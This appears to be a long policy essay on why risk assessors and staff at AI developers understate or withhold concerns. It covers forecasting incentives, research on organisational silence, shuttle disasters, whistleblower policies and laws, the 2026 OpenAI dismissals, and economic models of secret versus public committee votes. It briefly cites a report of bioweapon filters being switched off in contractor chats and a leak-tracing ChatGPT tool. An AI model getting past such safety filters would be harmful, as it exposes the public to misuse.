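One remedy is to separate the person who estimates the risk from the person who decides what to do about it. If the assessor estimated a 40% risk, the chief executive could still launch the model but would have to explain why in writing. An assessor who isn't responsible for the launch has less reason to understate the risk, though one who owns company shares still has some. A developer could also borrow from the study of joint loans by having two teams assess the same model, one of them outside the company, and investigating any large difference.

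Graduated consequences also reduce the temptation to stay silent. In the model, a company that sees a 25% chance that it has crossed the threshold stays silent if declaring costs 6. If declaring led only to outside testing and a narrower release, at a cost of 2, the company would report any estimate above 20%, including this one. Karnofsky similarly found that targets at Anthropic worked best when they were ambitious but achievable, because staff worked hard to meet them. But every new step creates another line that a company may want to stay below, as banks do at the edge of the green zone. A consequence mild enough to encourage honesty may also be too mild for a truly dangerous model.

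The third remedy is to check forecasts against events and penalise those who were too optimistic. Bank regulators already do this, but their penalties can be too weak to remove the gain from underreporting. The basic capital requirement for trading risk is three times a bank's reported ten-day risk estimate, rising to four times after ten losses in a year larger than forecast. A bank whose honest estimate is $100 million should hold $300 million. If it reports $75 million, it holds $225 million, and even the maximum penalty only raises that to the $300 million it should have held from the start. The bank would also face more scrutiny, but by then it might find capital easier to raise.

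Detection is also uncertain. Suppose a bank's losses exceed its reported figure on 2% of days, twice as often as they should. If each day's result is independent, the bank still has about a 44% chance of staying in the green zone over 250 trading days. An AI developer that releases a major model every few months has far fewer results to check.

Developers could get more results by also scoring forecasts of smaller events, such as whether outsiders will break a safeguard within 90 days. If an assessor repeatedly gives such events a 10% chance and they happen 40% of the time, the company has found a bias that an anonymous survey would miss. A poor record should reduce the weight given to the assessor's next forecast but not affect the launch, because the company would then again have a reason to prefer one answer.

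## Why employees raise or withhold concerns

Scoring forecasts against what happened can show that an assessor was too optimistic, but it takes months. A colleague may notice much sooner that a test was too easy or a summary too mild. That colleague must then decide whether to tell someone who could act on it, and research on many kinds of organisation suggests that people often keep quiet.

### Fear and futility

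In *Organizational Silence* (2000), the management researchers Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued that employees stay silent mainly because they think speaking up is dangerous or useless. Managers can encourage both beliefs without meaning to, for example by treating disagreement as disloyalty or assuming they know best.

Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin then asked 40 employees about their own experience, in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003). Of these, 85% had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. When they explained why, 30% said they feared a bad label, such as "complainer", 25% thought speaking up would make no difference, and 22.5% feared punishment, such as losing a promotion. The sample was too small for the exact percentages to mean much, but the study does suggest that a rule against retaliation solves only part of the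 problem, because it can't stop colleagues from thinking badly of someone who raises concerns.

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer thinks a safety test is badly designed. Fixing it is worth 100 points to her, and she sees a 5% chance that her objection will get it fixed, so her expected gain is 5 points. She also sees a 10% chance that objecting will damage her career, which she counts as a loss of 40 points. Her expected loss is therefore 4 points, so she objects. Then she sees two colleagues' objections change nothing and lowers her 5% estimate to 3%. Her expected gain is now 3 points, less than her expected loss, so she keeps quiet, although nobody has threatened her. An anonymous channel could reduce her expected loss almost to zero, but it might also reduce her chance of success, because managers would find it harder to ask her what she meant.

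Most people probably don't work it out like this. James Detert and Amy Edmondson found in *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011) that employees tend to follow unspoken rules. From interviews with nearly 200 employees of a large technology company, and surveys of people who worked elsewhere, they identified five:

- Don't criticise something the boss may have helped to create.
- Don't raise a problem without solid data or a solution.
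- Don't go over the boss's head.
- Don't embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Expect speaking up to hurt your career.

People who believed more strongly in unspoken rules against speaking up, such as the rule that a concern needs solid data, reported staying silent more often, even after the researchers controlled for other influences. If staff bring these rules from earlier jobs, a new manager who sincerely welcomes criticism may still not hear any. The rule about solid data is especially unhelpful in AI risk review, where a concern may begin as a vague impression, like the feeling among OpenAI's testers that a GPT-4o update was slightly off.

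### Why better hospital units recorded more errors

In the 1990s Edmondson studied drug errors in eight units of two hospitals. She expected the units with the best leadership and teamwork to have the fewest errors. Instead, those units had the most detected errors, and the rates differed about tenfold between units (*Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, 1996).

Her explanation was that nurses in the well-led units talked about their mistakes, so the investigators who read patients' charts and visited the units could find out about them, while nurses elsewhere who feared blame hid theirs. A research assistant who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results then observed the units, and his ranking of their openness closely matched the ranking by detected errors. The study covered only eight units, and the well-led ones may really have made more mistakes, but it is hard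 to see why good leadership would cause that.

Edmondson later studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999). She defined psychological safety as a shared belief that a team is safe for interpersonal risks, such as admitting an error or asking a basic question. Teams with more psychological safety discussed errors and sought feedback more often, and observers outside the team rated their performance higher. Good performance could also explain some of this link, since it is easier to admit mistakes in a team that is doing well.

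A 2020 study of nearly two million internal hotline reports at more than 1,000 American companies found that companies with more reports tended to have fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports employees who raise concerns, cites the study in its *AI Companies* as a reason for developers to take their reporting systems seriously.

A director of an AI developer who sees no objections to a launch can't tell whether the launch is safe or staff are withholding concerns. Suppose one team has 20 problems that its staff could report, and they report 10% of them, or two. Another team has five, and its staff report 80%, or four. Judged by the number of reports, the first team looks safer, even though it has more problems.

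A director who counts formal objections also needs a measure that depends less on people's willingness to speak. In an anonymous survey, for example, ten of sixty staff might say they had serious doubts about a launch that drew no formal objection. An internal auditor could also put a known flaw into a draft report and count how many reviewers mention it.

### Appointed critics

If few people will object, a company can assign someone to do so. This devil's advocate is less likely to annoy colleagues because everybody knows that objecting is the job, but that knowledge also seems to make the objections less useful.

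In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers had groups discuss how much compensation to award in a personal injury case. Some groups included a person who sincerely disagreed with the rest, and others included a person playing devil's advocate. The groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions. They did so even compared with groups whose devil's advocate was known to hold the view she argued, so the role itself seems to weaken the effect of dissent. Nemeth also warned that a staged objection can make people more confident because they feel they have considered the other side.

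An appointed critic still seems better than none. Charles Schwenk (1990) combined earlier experiments and found that devil's advocacy generally led to better decisions than relying on one expert's recommendation. But a developer that can find a sincere dissenter should ask that person, rather than someone who supports the launch, to write the case against it.

Anthropic had a Claude model, Mythos 5, review the company's August risk report and gave it access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A model has no career to protect, and it can find doubts that employees mentioned to each other but never sent to the report's writers. However, employees may become more careful about what they write if they know a reviewer will read their messages.

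### Challenger and Columbia

Even sincere objections can be weakened before they reach the decision-maker, as happened before both NASA space shuttle disasters. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching Challenger the next morning. They feared that in cold weather the rubber O-rings sealing the booster joints would let hot gas through. They wanted to wait until it was at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature at the coldest previous launch, and the forecast was far below that.

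According to a presidential commission chaired by William Rogers, NASA managers challenged the advice, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately, and one told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. They overruled the engineers and recommended a launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven people on board died.

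The warning became weaker at each step. The engineers named a minimum temperature, but in its final advice their company called the evidence inconclusive and left out the temperature limit. The NASA managers who had heard the argument didn't mention it to the officials with final authority over the launch. The commission thought it highly unlikely that those officials would have gone ahead if they had known all the facts. Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive could be in a similar position, because nobody is required to pass on minority views from the Safety Advisory Group.

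The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, also found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lowest from management. In one meeting, it took him a few minutes to find a disagreement that had not come out in NASA's formal reviews. He had several engineers and their manager write down the chance of an engine failure on separate pieces of paper. The engineers' figures were around 1 in 200 or 1 in 300, and the manager, when pressed, gave 1 in 100,000.

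In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the space shuttle Columbia's left wing during launch. Engineers asked three times for images of the damage, but managers did not obtain them. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), someone would normally have had to prove that the shuttle was safe, but the engineers had to prove that it was unsafe. They needed the images to do so. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, drafted an email calling the refusal close to irresponsible but never sent it. He told investigators that he didn't want to jump the chain of command, and a rule against doing so is among those that Detert and Edmondson later identified.

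The engineers' written analysis was also too mild. Readers of one slide saw a reassuring title and learned only near the bottom that the foam was about 640 times larger than the pieces in the test data. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing another seven people.

Warnings look clearer to investigators after a disaster than they did at the time, and engineers also raised concerns before many flights that ended safely. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA had gradually come to accept O-ring damage as normal because earlier flights had survived it. If she is right, the managers were not knowingly ignoring a danger, and blunter warnings from engineers might not have changed the managers' minds. Both inquiries still support two precautions for an AI developer. Decision-makers should see objections in the objectors' own words, and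 they should not require proof of danger from people who lack the means to get it.

### OpenAI's exit terms

Until May 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise the company if they wanted to keep equity they had already earned. According to The Information, OpenAI removed the policy after it became public. OpenAI also told former employees that it would not enforce the terms.

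When Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign his exit agreement, he risked about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth, according to AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?*. AIWI also repeats an online estimate that the terms had bound more than 500 former employees for life. The agreements applied only to people who left, but they probably also made current employees less willing to raise concerns if they expected to leave one day and wanted to keep their shares.

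In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of AI developers published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to give up non-disparagement agreements and provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. Anthropic now promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. If an agreement includes a non-disparagement clause, the person who signed it may disclose that the clause exists.

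### Reporting channels at AI developers

OpenAI published its internal whistleblowing policy in October 2024, and Anthropic published a narrower one in December 2025. Both companies have since expanded their policies.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What staff can report | Possible breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy | Breaches of law or company rules, and AI safety concerns such as gaps in testing |
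| Anonymous reports | Yes | Yes |
| Who handles a report | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or an executive who does not report to the officer | The compliance team, with experts and senior leaders for AI safety concerns |
| What follows | A prompt investigation and quarterly updates to the board | An acknowledgement in two working days and an update within 30 days |

Under Anthropic's first published policy, a complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer went to the company's president (AIWI, *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy*, 2025). At least one recipient of such a complaint must now be a board member. In early 2026, Anthropic also added a way to make informal inquiries about possible breaches, which could help employees who are uneasy but lack the evidence for an accusation.

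Anthropic's channel still covers only breaches of its policy. A biologist who thinks a colleague has underestimated a risk in good faith has no breach to report, so she would have to raise her concern in the comments that Anthropic collects on its risk reports. OpenAI's category of AI safety concerns is broader and might cover her disagreement if she could trace it to a gap in the testing.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that OpenAI had at least partly followed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. In particular, OpenAI gave its compliance team a bigger role after critics objected that complaints went through the legal team. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out that those lawyers would also have to defend the company against the complaint. AIWI was still unsure how independent the compliance team was from executives, and found no way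 to appeal to the board's Safety and Security Committee.

Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI had not published full whistleblowing policies by January 2026. xAI's safety framework does promise anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation. Stelling and colleagues gave the company 75% for its speak-up culture but would have liked more detail.

Few whistleblowing policies seem to protect the reports that matter most for candour. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, scored eight companies on how their policies handle several kinds of concern in its *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025). Three companies scored ten points for protecting people who report breaches of safety commitments, and the other five scored zero. Only two scored any points on a criterion that includes reports of the company deceiving outside evaluators or suppressing test results. Some companies may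 have scored zero only because they had not disclosed their policies.

### Whistleblower law

A section of California's Labor Code, summarised by LawAI, already protected employees who reported violations of the law to the government or inside a company. But *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) pointed out that a developer could ignore its own safety policy when releasing a model without breaking any law. An employee who reported this might have had no protection.

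California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, narrowed the gap. Large developers must now publish a safety framework and follow it, so ignoring the framework can be illegal. The law also protects certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report it to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone at the company with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but they are protected even if they turn out to be wrong.

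However, these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who found a worrying result might have to rely on the older law. SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

Large developers must also give employees covered by the law an anonymous reporting channel, send each reporter monthly updates, and brief officers and directors every quarter. AIWI noted that OpenAI's January policy seemed to open its anonymous channel to all employees, which is more than the law requires. But the policy didn't explicitly promise the monthly updates or quarterly briefings. OpenAI may provide them anyway, but an employee deciding whether to speak couldn't tell from the policy.

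US federal law is weaker. In *Digital Realty* (2018), the Supreme Court decided that the Dodd-Frank Act's protection against retaliation does not cover people who report only inside their company and not to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill some gaps, but Congress had not passed it by January 2026.

The EU Whistleblower Directive covers breaches of the AI Act. It requires companies with at least 50 workers to provide a confidential channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within about three months. Workers can also go straight to the authorities. An employer that then dismisses or demotes the worker must prove it had another reason.

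These laws help employees who have seen a breach or an obvious danger much more than those who disagree with a judgement. If a reviewer put a risk at 8% and her manager changed it to "low", she would first have to show that the change broke a rule or concealed a serious danger. Most disagreements in a risk review are probably less clear-cut than that.

### How much staff use the channels

None of the major developers publishes figures on how many reports it receives or what happens to them, according to AIWI. In a 2024 Dutch study, 54% of 70 large companies published such statistics. Anthropic has promised to monitor how its system works, and has informally given METR some information about the system's use. The hospital study suggests that a count of reports alone could mislead, so companies would also need to publish how many reports led to a correction and how many of the people who made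 them later left the company.

Evidence from staff is thin too. AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors and found that many didn't know about their company's reporting system or didn't understand it. Some suspected that reporting would be useless or even a trap. One respondent expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using official channels rather than dismissal. AIWI campaigns for whistleblowers and probably hears more from unhappy staff, so its findings can't show how common these fears are. It has since invited staff at six developers to take its anonymous survey on the barriers to speaking up, and plans to publish a report.

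AIWI also warns employees that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally. But most whistleblowers report internally first, including about 75% of those whose cases succeeded at the SEC in 2021. If both percentages described the same group, internal reporters would suffer retaliation about six times as often as people who went straight to the regulator. They describe different groups, though, and an employer can't easily punish someone for a report it doesn't know about.

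Employees may also hold back when outside reviewers visit. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out that a launch or a rise in the company's value can act as a collective reward. An employee who tells a reviewer about a serious problem could therefore cost herself and her colleagues money. Staff may also worry about breaking their confidentiality agreements. The paper recommends private interviews and a clear explanation of what employees may share, and a dispute at OpenAI later showed why this explanation matters.

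### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni had helped to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, the two outside organisations that examined OpenAI's records of the attack. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed this access for work and couldn't get IT to remove it.

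OpenAI denied that it was punishing criticism. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR all three researchers had broken its policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the problems went beyond work with an outside evaluator. NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings* reports that the company also referred to a "significant breach of trust" that the researchers had not disclosed. OpenAI did not explain what the breach was.

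Neither side has published enough to settle the matter. The three had been outspoken. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes an earlier post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. This could mean that OpenAI tolerated criticism until the three broke its information rules, or that its tolerance had run out. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin thought it suspicious that the company gave three different reasons in simultaneous meetings. He also mentioned a Wall Street Journal report that the firings grew out of a leak investigation, which would fit OpenAI's account better.

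The dismissals could discourage other staff whichever side is right. An employee who doesn't know what Korbak told METR can't tell which conversations are safe, and the simplest way to avoid trouble is to have fewer of them. OpenAI could reduce this fear by publishing examples of what staff may and may not tell outside assessors, without discussing the three cases. The three researchers warned that their dismissal was already having a chilling effect. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) went further and took the firings as evidence of the dangers of self-regulation. Koch leads AIWI, so he is not a neutral source.

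Staff had another reason to be careful. According to AIWI, OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT that compared news stories based on leaks with internal messages and documents to work out which employees had seen the information. OpenAI has good reasons to look for leaks, which could expose a model's weights or a way round its safeguards, but the same tool could help identify somebody who anonymously reported a safety problem to a journalist.

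### Public dissent in 2026

Some employees have nonetheless spoken publicly. After the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, over a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to slow the pace of AI development. Wang put the number at 1,386 and guessed that they were 8–10% of all staff at the leading developers. So many signatures are good evidence that worry about the pace extends well beyond a few safety researchers.

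The signatures are much weaker evidence about the roughly 90% who didn't sign. Some may have thought the pace was fine, while others may have disliked the proposal, missed the letter or feared the consequences of signing. Signing also doesn't mean that someone was unable to speak internally. An engineer could have been completely frank with her managers about a model's dangers and then signed because she thought the whole industry needed to slow down.

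Outsiders can learn more from a resignation about how strongly one person feels than about how many people are worried. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, quit in September and warned that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, so he seems to have given up money by leaving. That makes it easier to believe he was sincere, but it isn't evidence that his prediction is accurate.

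Other departures had less to do with risk review. In February Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned with a public letter about a world in peril and the difficulty of living up to one's values, but he didn't describe a particular release decision. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, left the same month over advertising in ChatGPT. Not all such departures are evidence of suppressed safety warnings.

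Anonymous accounts can give a closer view of companies' internal debates. In November, more than two dozen sources described those at Anthropic and OpenAI to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Many employees no longer believed that the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Several thought executives were out of touch with the danger. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been clear it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and cited a delay in work on a recent model to improve security. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

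Sources who agree to talk to a journalist are unlikely to be typical of their colleagues. These sources described open arguments about whether to release or train models, so at least some staff were willing to disagree at work. They seem to have worried more that executives would choose profit anyway than that nobody could speak, which is closer to a sense of futility than to fear. In California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, the state's Attorney General makes a related allegation, blaming an internal culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

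Comparing companies by their number of public critics would repeat the mistake Edmondson nearly made with the hospitals. Of 16 anonymous disclosures that AIWI collected from AI and technology companies, six concerned OpenAI and five xAI. OpenAI may have more problems than its rivals, more staff who feel able to speak, or more journalists looking for sources. A company may have no public critics because it is safe and candid, or because its staff are afraid to speak.

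## Theories of how secrecy affects expert committees

People can hide doubts at work even when they don't fear punishment. In economists' models of expert committees, members often risk nothing worse than looking less able than their colleagues, but that can be enough to keep them from saying what they know. The models differ on whether secrecy helps, mostly because economists make different assumptions about what members want and what outsiders can see.

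### The common model

In these theories, each committee member has private evidence about which decision is right, such as results from tests that only she ran. The evidence points to the right decision more often than not, but it can mislead her. She wants the committee to decide correctly, and she also wants certain observers, such as the public, a future employer or her boss, to think she is competent or, in some versions, loyal.

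A reviewer values a right decision over a wrong one by an amount *V*. Her rating is the probability a reader assigns to her being a strong reviewer, and *W* is the value she would put on that rating rising from 0% to 100%. If honesty makes a right decision 20 percentage points more likely but lowers her rating by 15 points, she is honest only when 0.20 × *V* is greater than 0.15 × *W*.

### Three reviewers

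Suppose three reviewers vote on whether a model is dangerous, and the two answers are equally likely. Each reviewer is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right 34.3% of the time (0.7³), and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3), so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With five such reviewers, the majority would be right 83.7% of the time. This advantage of larger groups is known as the Condorcet jury theorem. Li and Suen (2009) start their survey of the field, *Decision-making in Committees*, from this theorem.

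If the second and third reviewers copy the first, the committee is right only 70% of the time, the same as one person working alone. Accuracy is the same if only one of them copies, because that reviewer and the first already form a majority.

To see why a capable person might copy, suppose half the reviewers are strong and right 90% of the time, while the other half are weak and right 50% of the time. The average is still 70%, and no reviewer knows which kind she is. A reader who never learns whether the model was dangerous can still judge the reviewers by comparing their votes, because strong reviewers agree with their colleagues more often. If the reader assumes the votes are honest and starts with a rating of 50% for everyone, the ratings change as follows.

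| How the three voted | Rating of each member |
|---|---|
| All the same way | 61% |
| Two against one | 50% for the two, 31% for the lone dissenter |

Now suppose the first reviewer says "safe" and the second has equally good evidence of danger, so she thinks the two answers are equally likely to be right. If she says "dangerous", the third reviewer breaks the tie, and the committee is right 70% of the time. If she copies the first reviewer, the committee says "safe" and is right 50% of the time. Her honesty therefore raises the committee's accuracy by 20 percentage points.

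Answering honestly instead of copying lowers her average rating by about 15 points. The third reviewer is equally likely to side with either view, so if she answers honestly, she is either the lone dissenter or in a majority of two, and her rating averages about 40%. If she copies, she is in either a unanimous committee or a majority of two, and her rating averages about 55%. She is honest only if *W* is less than about 1.3 times *V*.

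Publicity can cause copying by adding readers whose opinion matters to a committee member, which raises *W*. A senior person in the room can also cause it, especially by speaking first. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat 2005) describes a 1993 model by the economist Canice Prendergast in which an employee investigates a question on which her boss already has an impression. If her pay depends on her report and she has some idea of what the boss thinks, she slants the report towards it. The boss can get full honesty by making her pay independent of the report, but then she makes as little effort as possible.

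Readers who know that reviewers copy one another shouldn't be impressed when the reviewers agree. Copying can continue anyway, because a reviewer who dissents may look worse than one who goes along.

### Watching advice and watching outcomes

Prat's model has a single expert who cares only about her reputation and doesn't know how able she is. He compares what happens when her boss can see her recommendation with what happens when the boss can see only whether it turned out to be right.

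His main example is abstract but translates easily into a safety test. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an AI model has a hidden ability, and half of all testers are good. A good tester always finds the ability when it is there but guesses when it isn't, while a bad tester always guesses. Testers who report what they find are right five times out of eight.

If the boss learns only whether the tester's report was right, a correct report raises his estimate of the chance that she is good from 50% to 60%, and a wrong one lowers it to 40%. She therefore tries to be right and reports what she found. But if he also sees what she reported, he knows that a tester who missed a hidden ability is bad, because good testers never miss one. A false alarm hurts her reputation no more than correctly reporting that there is no hidden ability. Her safest course is to report a hidden ability every time. Her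 reports are then right only half the time, and the boss can't tell good testers from bad ones.

In this case publicity makes the tester raise too many alarms, but it would make her too reassuring if good testers stood out by recognising harmless models. The direction of the bias depends on what readers expect a good reviewer to say, so publicity may not produce the bland reports that defenders of confidential review usually worry about.

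The bias also depends on how much better good testers are at recognising the ability than at recognising its absence. If they recognised its absence at least 75% of the time, instead of guessing, testers could still report honestly when their reports were published. The boss would then gain from seeing the reports, because they would help him identify the good testers.

Prat found that only the fear of being proved wrong deters an expert from conforming, so the more likely a boss is to learn the outcome, the more closely the boss can safely watch the expert's recommendation. Likewise, in the three-reviewer example, a reader who learns the truth would rate a reviewer who was right at 64% and one who was wrong at 17%, however the others voted. The second reviewer, who thinks both answers equally likely, would then gain nothing by copying the first.

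This is a good argument for publishing named opinions after a delay, but it works only if people eventually learn whether the opinions were right, which may never happen with estimates of catastrophic risk.

Experts also have to believe that their advice will stay secret. Once an expert has given her advice, the boss always benefits from looking at it, and he benefits most in the cases where a promise not to look was most useful. An executive who promises anonymity will therefore be tempted to find out who said what, so someone else should keep the record of names.

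### Voting rules

Levy (2007), in *Decision making in committees*, modelled members who want to look able and, unlike Prat's expert, know their own ability. When votes are secret, outsiders judge every member by the committee's decision. Levy found that members then lean towards the side that the voting rule favours. For example, if a reform needs a supermajority, they vote against it more often. Publishing individual votes removes this effect and makes the committee more likely to accept reforms.

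If a release needs all three reviewers' votes and individual votes are secret, outsiders know how everyone voted when the committee approves it. When the committee refuses, they know only that at least one person voted no, so a reviewer who doubts her own judgement can reveal less about it by voting no.

Secret votes should therefore lead a committee to refuse more releases if a release needs a supermajority, and to order fewer halts if a halt needs one. A developer that keeps votes secret should choose its voting rule with this in mind. Levy found that a secret committee with the right rule may decide better than a public one.

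In Levy's model, committee members cannot talk before they vote. Fehrler and Hughes (2016), in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, let them talk and found that publicity, not secrecy, favours the status quo. In their model, a two-member committee makes a change only if both members vote for it. Some members are always right and the others are often wrong, and each knows which kind she is. In secret, members share an interest in getting the decision right, so they admit how sure they are and follow the better evidence. In public, nobody admits to weak evidence. A member who changed her mind between the discussion and the vote would reveal that she had been unsure, so she sticks to her first answer even if she now thinks it is wrong.

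Let *q* be the share of members who are always right and σ the accuracy of the rest. If *q* is 25% and σ is 60%, the average member is again right 70% of the time. The table shows how often a committee with these values makes each mistake when a release needs both votes.

| Mistake | Secret committee | Public committee |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model it should hold back | (1 − *q*)²(1 − σ) = 22.5% | (1 − *q*)²(1 − σ)² = 9% |
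| Holding back a model it should release | (1 − *q*)²(1 − σ) = 22.5% | 1 − (*q* + (1 − *q*)σ)² = 51% |

If models that should be stopped and models that should be released are equally common, the public committee makes more mistakes overall than the secret one, 30% against 22.5%, but fewer wrongful releases, which are the dangerous mistakes. The public committee is therefore preferable if a wrongful release is more than about 2.1 times as bad as a wrongful delay. But if a halt needs both votes, each committee's rates of wrongful release and wrongful delay swap, and the public committee would fail to stop 51% of the models it should stop.

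Fehrler and Hughes also predicted that publishing the votes but not the discussion would work as well as full secrecy, although their laboratory experiment contradicted this.

### The united front

*On Committees of Experts* (Visser and Swank, 2007) models a committee whose members share their evidence before they vote. The members start with the same view of a project, don't know how competent they are, and care about both the project's value and seeming well informed. Li and Suen point out that the model also assumes competent experts all have the same information about the decision. Outsiders who see a disagreement can therefore conclude that at least one member is not competent, so the members present a united front.

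The three reviewers would have a similar reason to hide a split. If one dissents openly, her rating falls to 31%, and each of her colleagues' ratings falls to 50%, from the 61% they would have had after a unanimous vote. Her colleagues therefore have a reason to ask her to drop her objection, or at least to keep it out of the record. Even if she was candid in the meeting, a director who read the minutes would not know that she had objected. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could hide a split from the chief executive in the same way.

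Concern for reputation also makes the less conventional decision more attractive. A committee that expects to reject a project will approve it only if its members' evidence agrees strongly enough in the project's favour, so outsiders take approval as a sign that the members are well informed. A rejection could mean either that all the members had evidence against the project or that their evidence conflicted. Members may therefore approve a project that they privately think is slightly worse than doing nothing.

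At a developer that nearly always launches, refusing a launch is the unconventional decision, so committee members who want to impress outsiders might refuse too often. But a refusal can impress outsiders only if they hear about it, and developers publish few refusals.

Visser and Swank also found that members manipulate their information when their preferences differ considerably from the decisive voter's. A safety reviewer might exaggerate her evidence of danger if she thinks the decisive voter is too keen to launch. Keeping the discussion from the public wouldn't stop her, because she is trying to influence a fellow committee member.

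### The case against secrecy

Secrecy can also lead reviewers to prepare less. Each member's preparation takes effort but benefits the whole committee, so members are tempted to leave it to one another. Gersbach and Hahn, in *Information Acquisition and Transparency in Committees*, found that members work harder when the process is transparent, which makes correct decisions more likely.

Suppose secrecy stops the three reviewers from copying but also makes each of them less accurate, because they prepare less. If individual accuracy falls from 70% to 60%, the majority is right only 64.8% of the time, compared with 70% when they copied. Secrecy improves the committee's decisions only if individual accuracy stays above about 64%. This comparison slightly understates the case for secrecy, though, because a reviewer who plans to copy has no reason to prepare either.

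Pressure from colleagues can replace some of the outside pressure that secrecy removes. In *Committees as Active Audiences*, Swank and Visser (2018) distinguished a member's reputation with colleagues, who hear her evidence, from her reputation with outsiders, who see only the committee's decision. The wish to impress colleagues makes members prepare more, and this effect grows with the size of the committee. The wish to impress outsiders gives members of a large committee almost no incentive to prepare, because one member's evidence rarely changes the decision. But a member's preparation can also rise or fall with how well prepared she expects her colleagues to be.

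A tougher voting rule may also help. Li and Suen show that a committee inclined to approve something can get its members to prepare better by committing to a higher standard of evidence than will seem necessary afterwards. An advisory body that expects to recommend most launches could adopt such a standard, though this would sometimes delay a model that its members think is safe enough.

Some reviewers may care more about pleasing their employer than about being right. Suppose the second reviewer would lose an amount *L* of her boss's favour by opposing a launch. She is then honest only if 0.20 × *V* is greater than 0.15 × *W* + *L*. Hiding the review from the public doesn't reduce *L*, and outsiders who might have admired her for resisting won't know that she did. Li and Suen find that a decision-maker can get better information by appointing committee members who are less partisan than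 himself. On this account, a chief executive who wants to launch would benefit from advisers who want it less.

Outsiders also need information to hold a committee to account. If they can't see who advised what, they can't press a company to replace a reviewer who is always wrong. Levy (2007), in *Decision–making procedures for committees of careerist experts*, weighs the accountability that supporters of transparency want against the risk that members will hide their private views in public.

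The two groups of models reach different conclusions largely because they are based on different assumptions about what members would do if nobody watched. An audience gives members a reason to pretend if they would otherwise prepare well and try to get the decision right, but a reason to behave better if they would otherwise neglect the work or favour their employer. Gersbach and Hahn find that transparency generally leaves committee members worse off, even when it improves their decisions, so reviewers' own opinions of transparency are a poor guide to which case is more common.

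### Who still reads a confidential review

Suppose *V* is 1. The second reviewer is then honest if *W* is below about 1.3. She values her rating with the public at 0.8, her rating with the chief executive at 1.0, and her rating with colleagues at 0.5.

| Who can see her opinion under her name | *W* | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Public, chief executive and colleagues | 2.3 | Copies |
| Chief executive and colleagues | 1.5 | Copies |
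| Colleagues only | 0.5 | Gives her own view |

In this example, hiding the review from the public but not from the chief executive makes it no more candid, because the career pressure remains. If the chief executive's opinion mattered less to the expert, say 0.6, hiding the review from the public would lower *W* from 1.9 to 1.1, and she would speak honestly. Confidentiality may therefore make some people in a meeting more candid but not others. A famous scientist with several job offers has less to fear from her boss than a junior employee on a work visa, but may worry more about public embarrassment.

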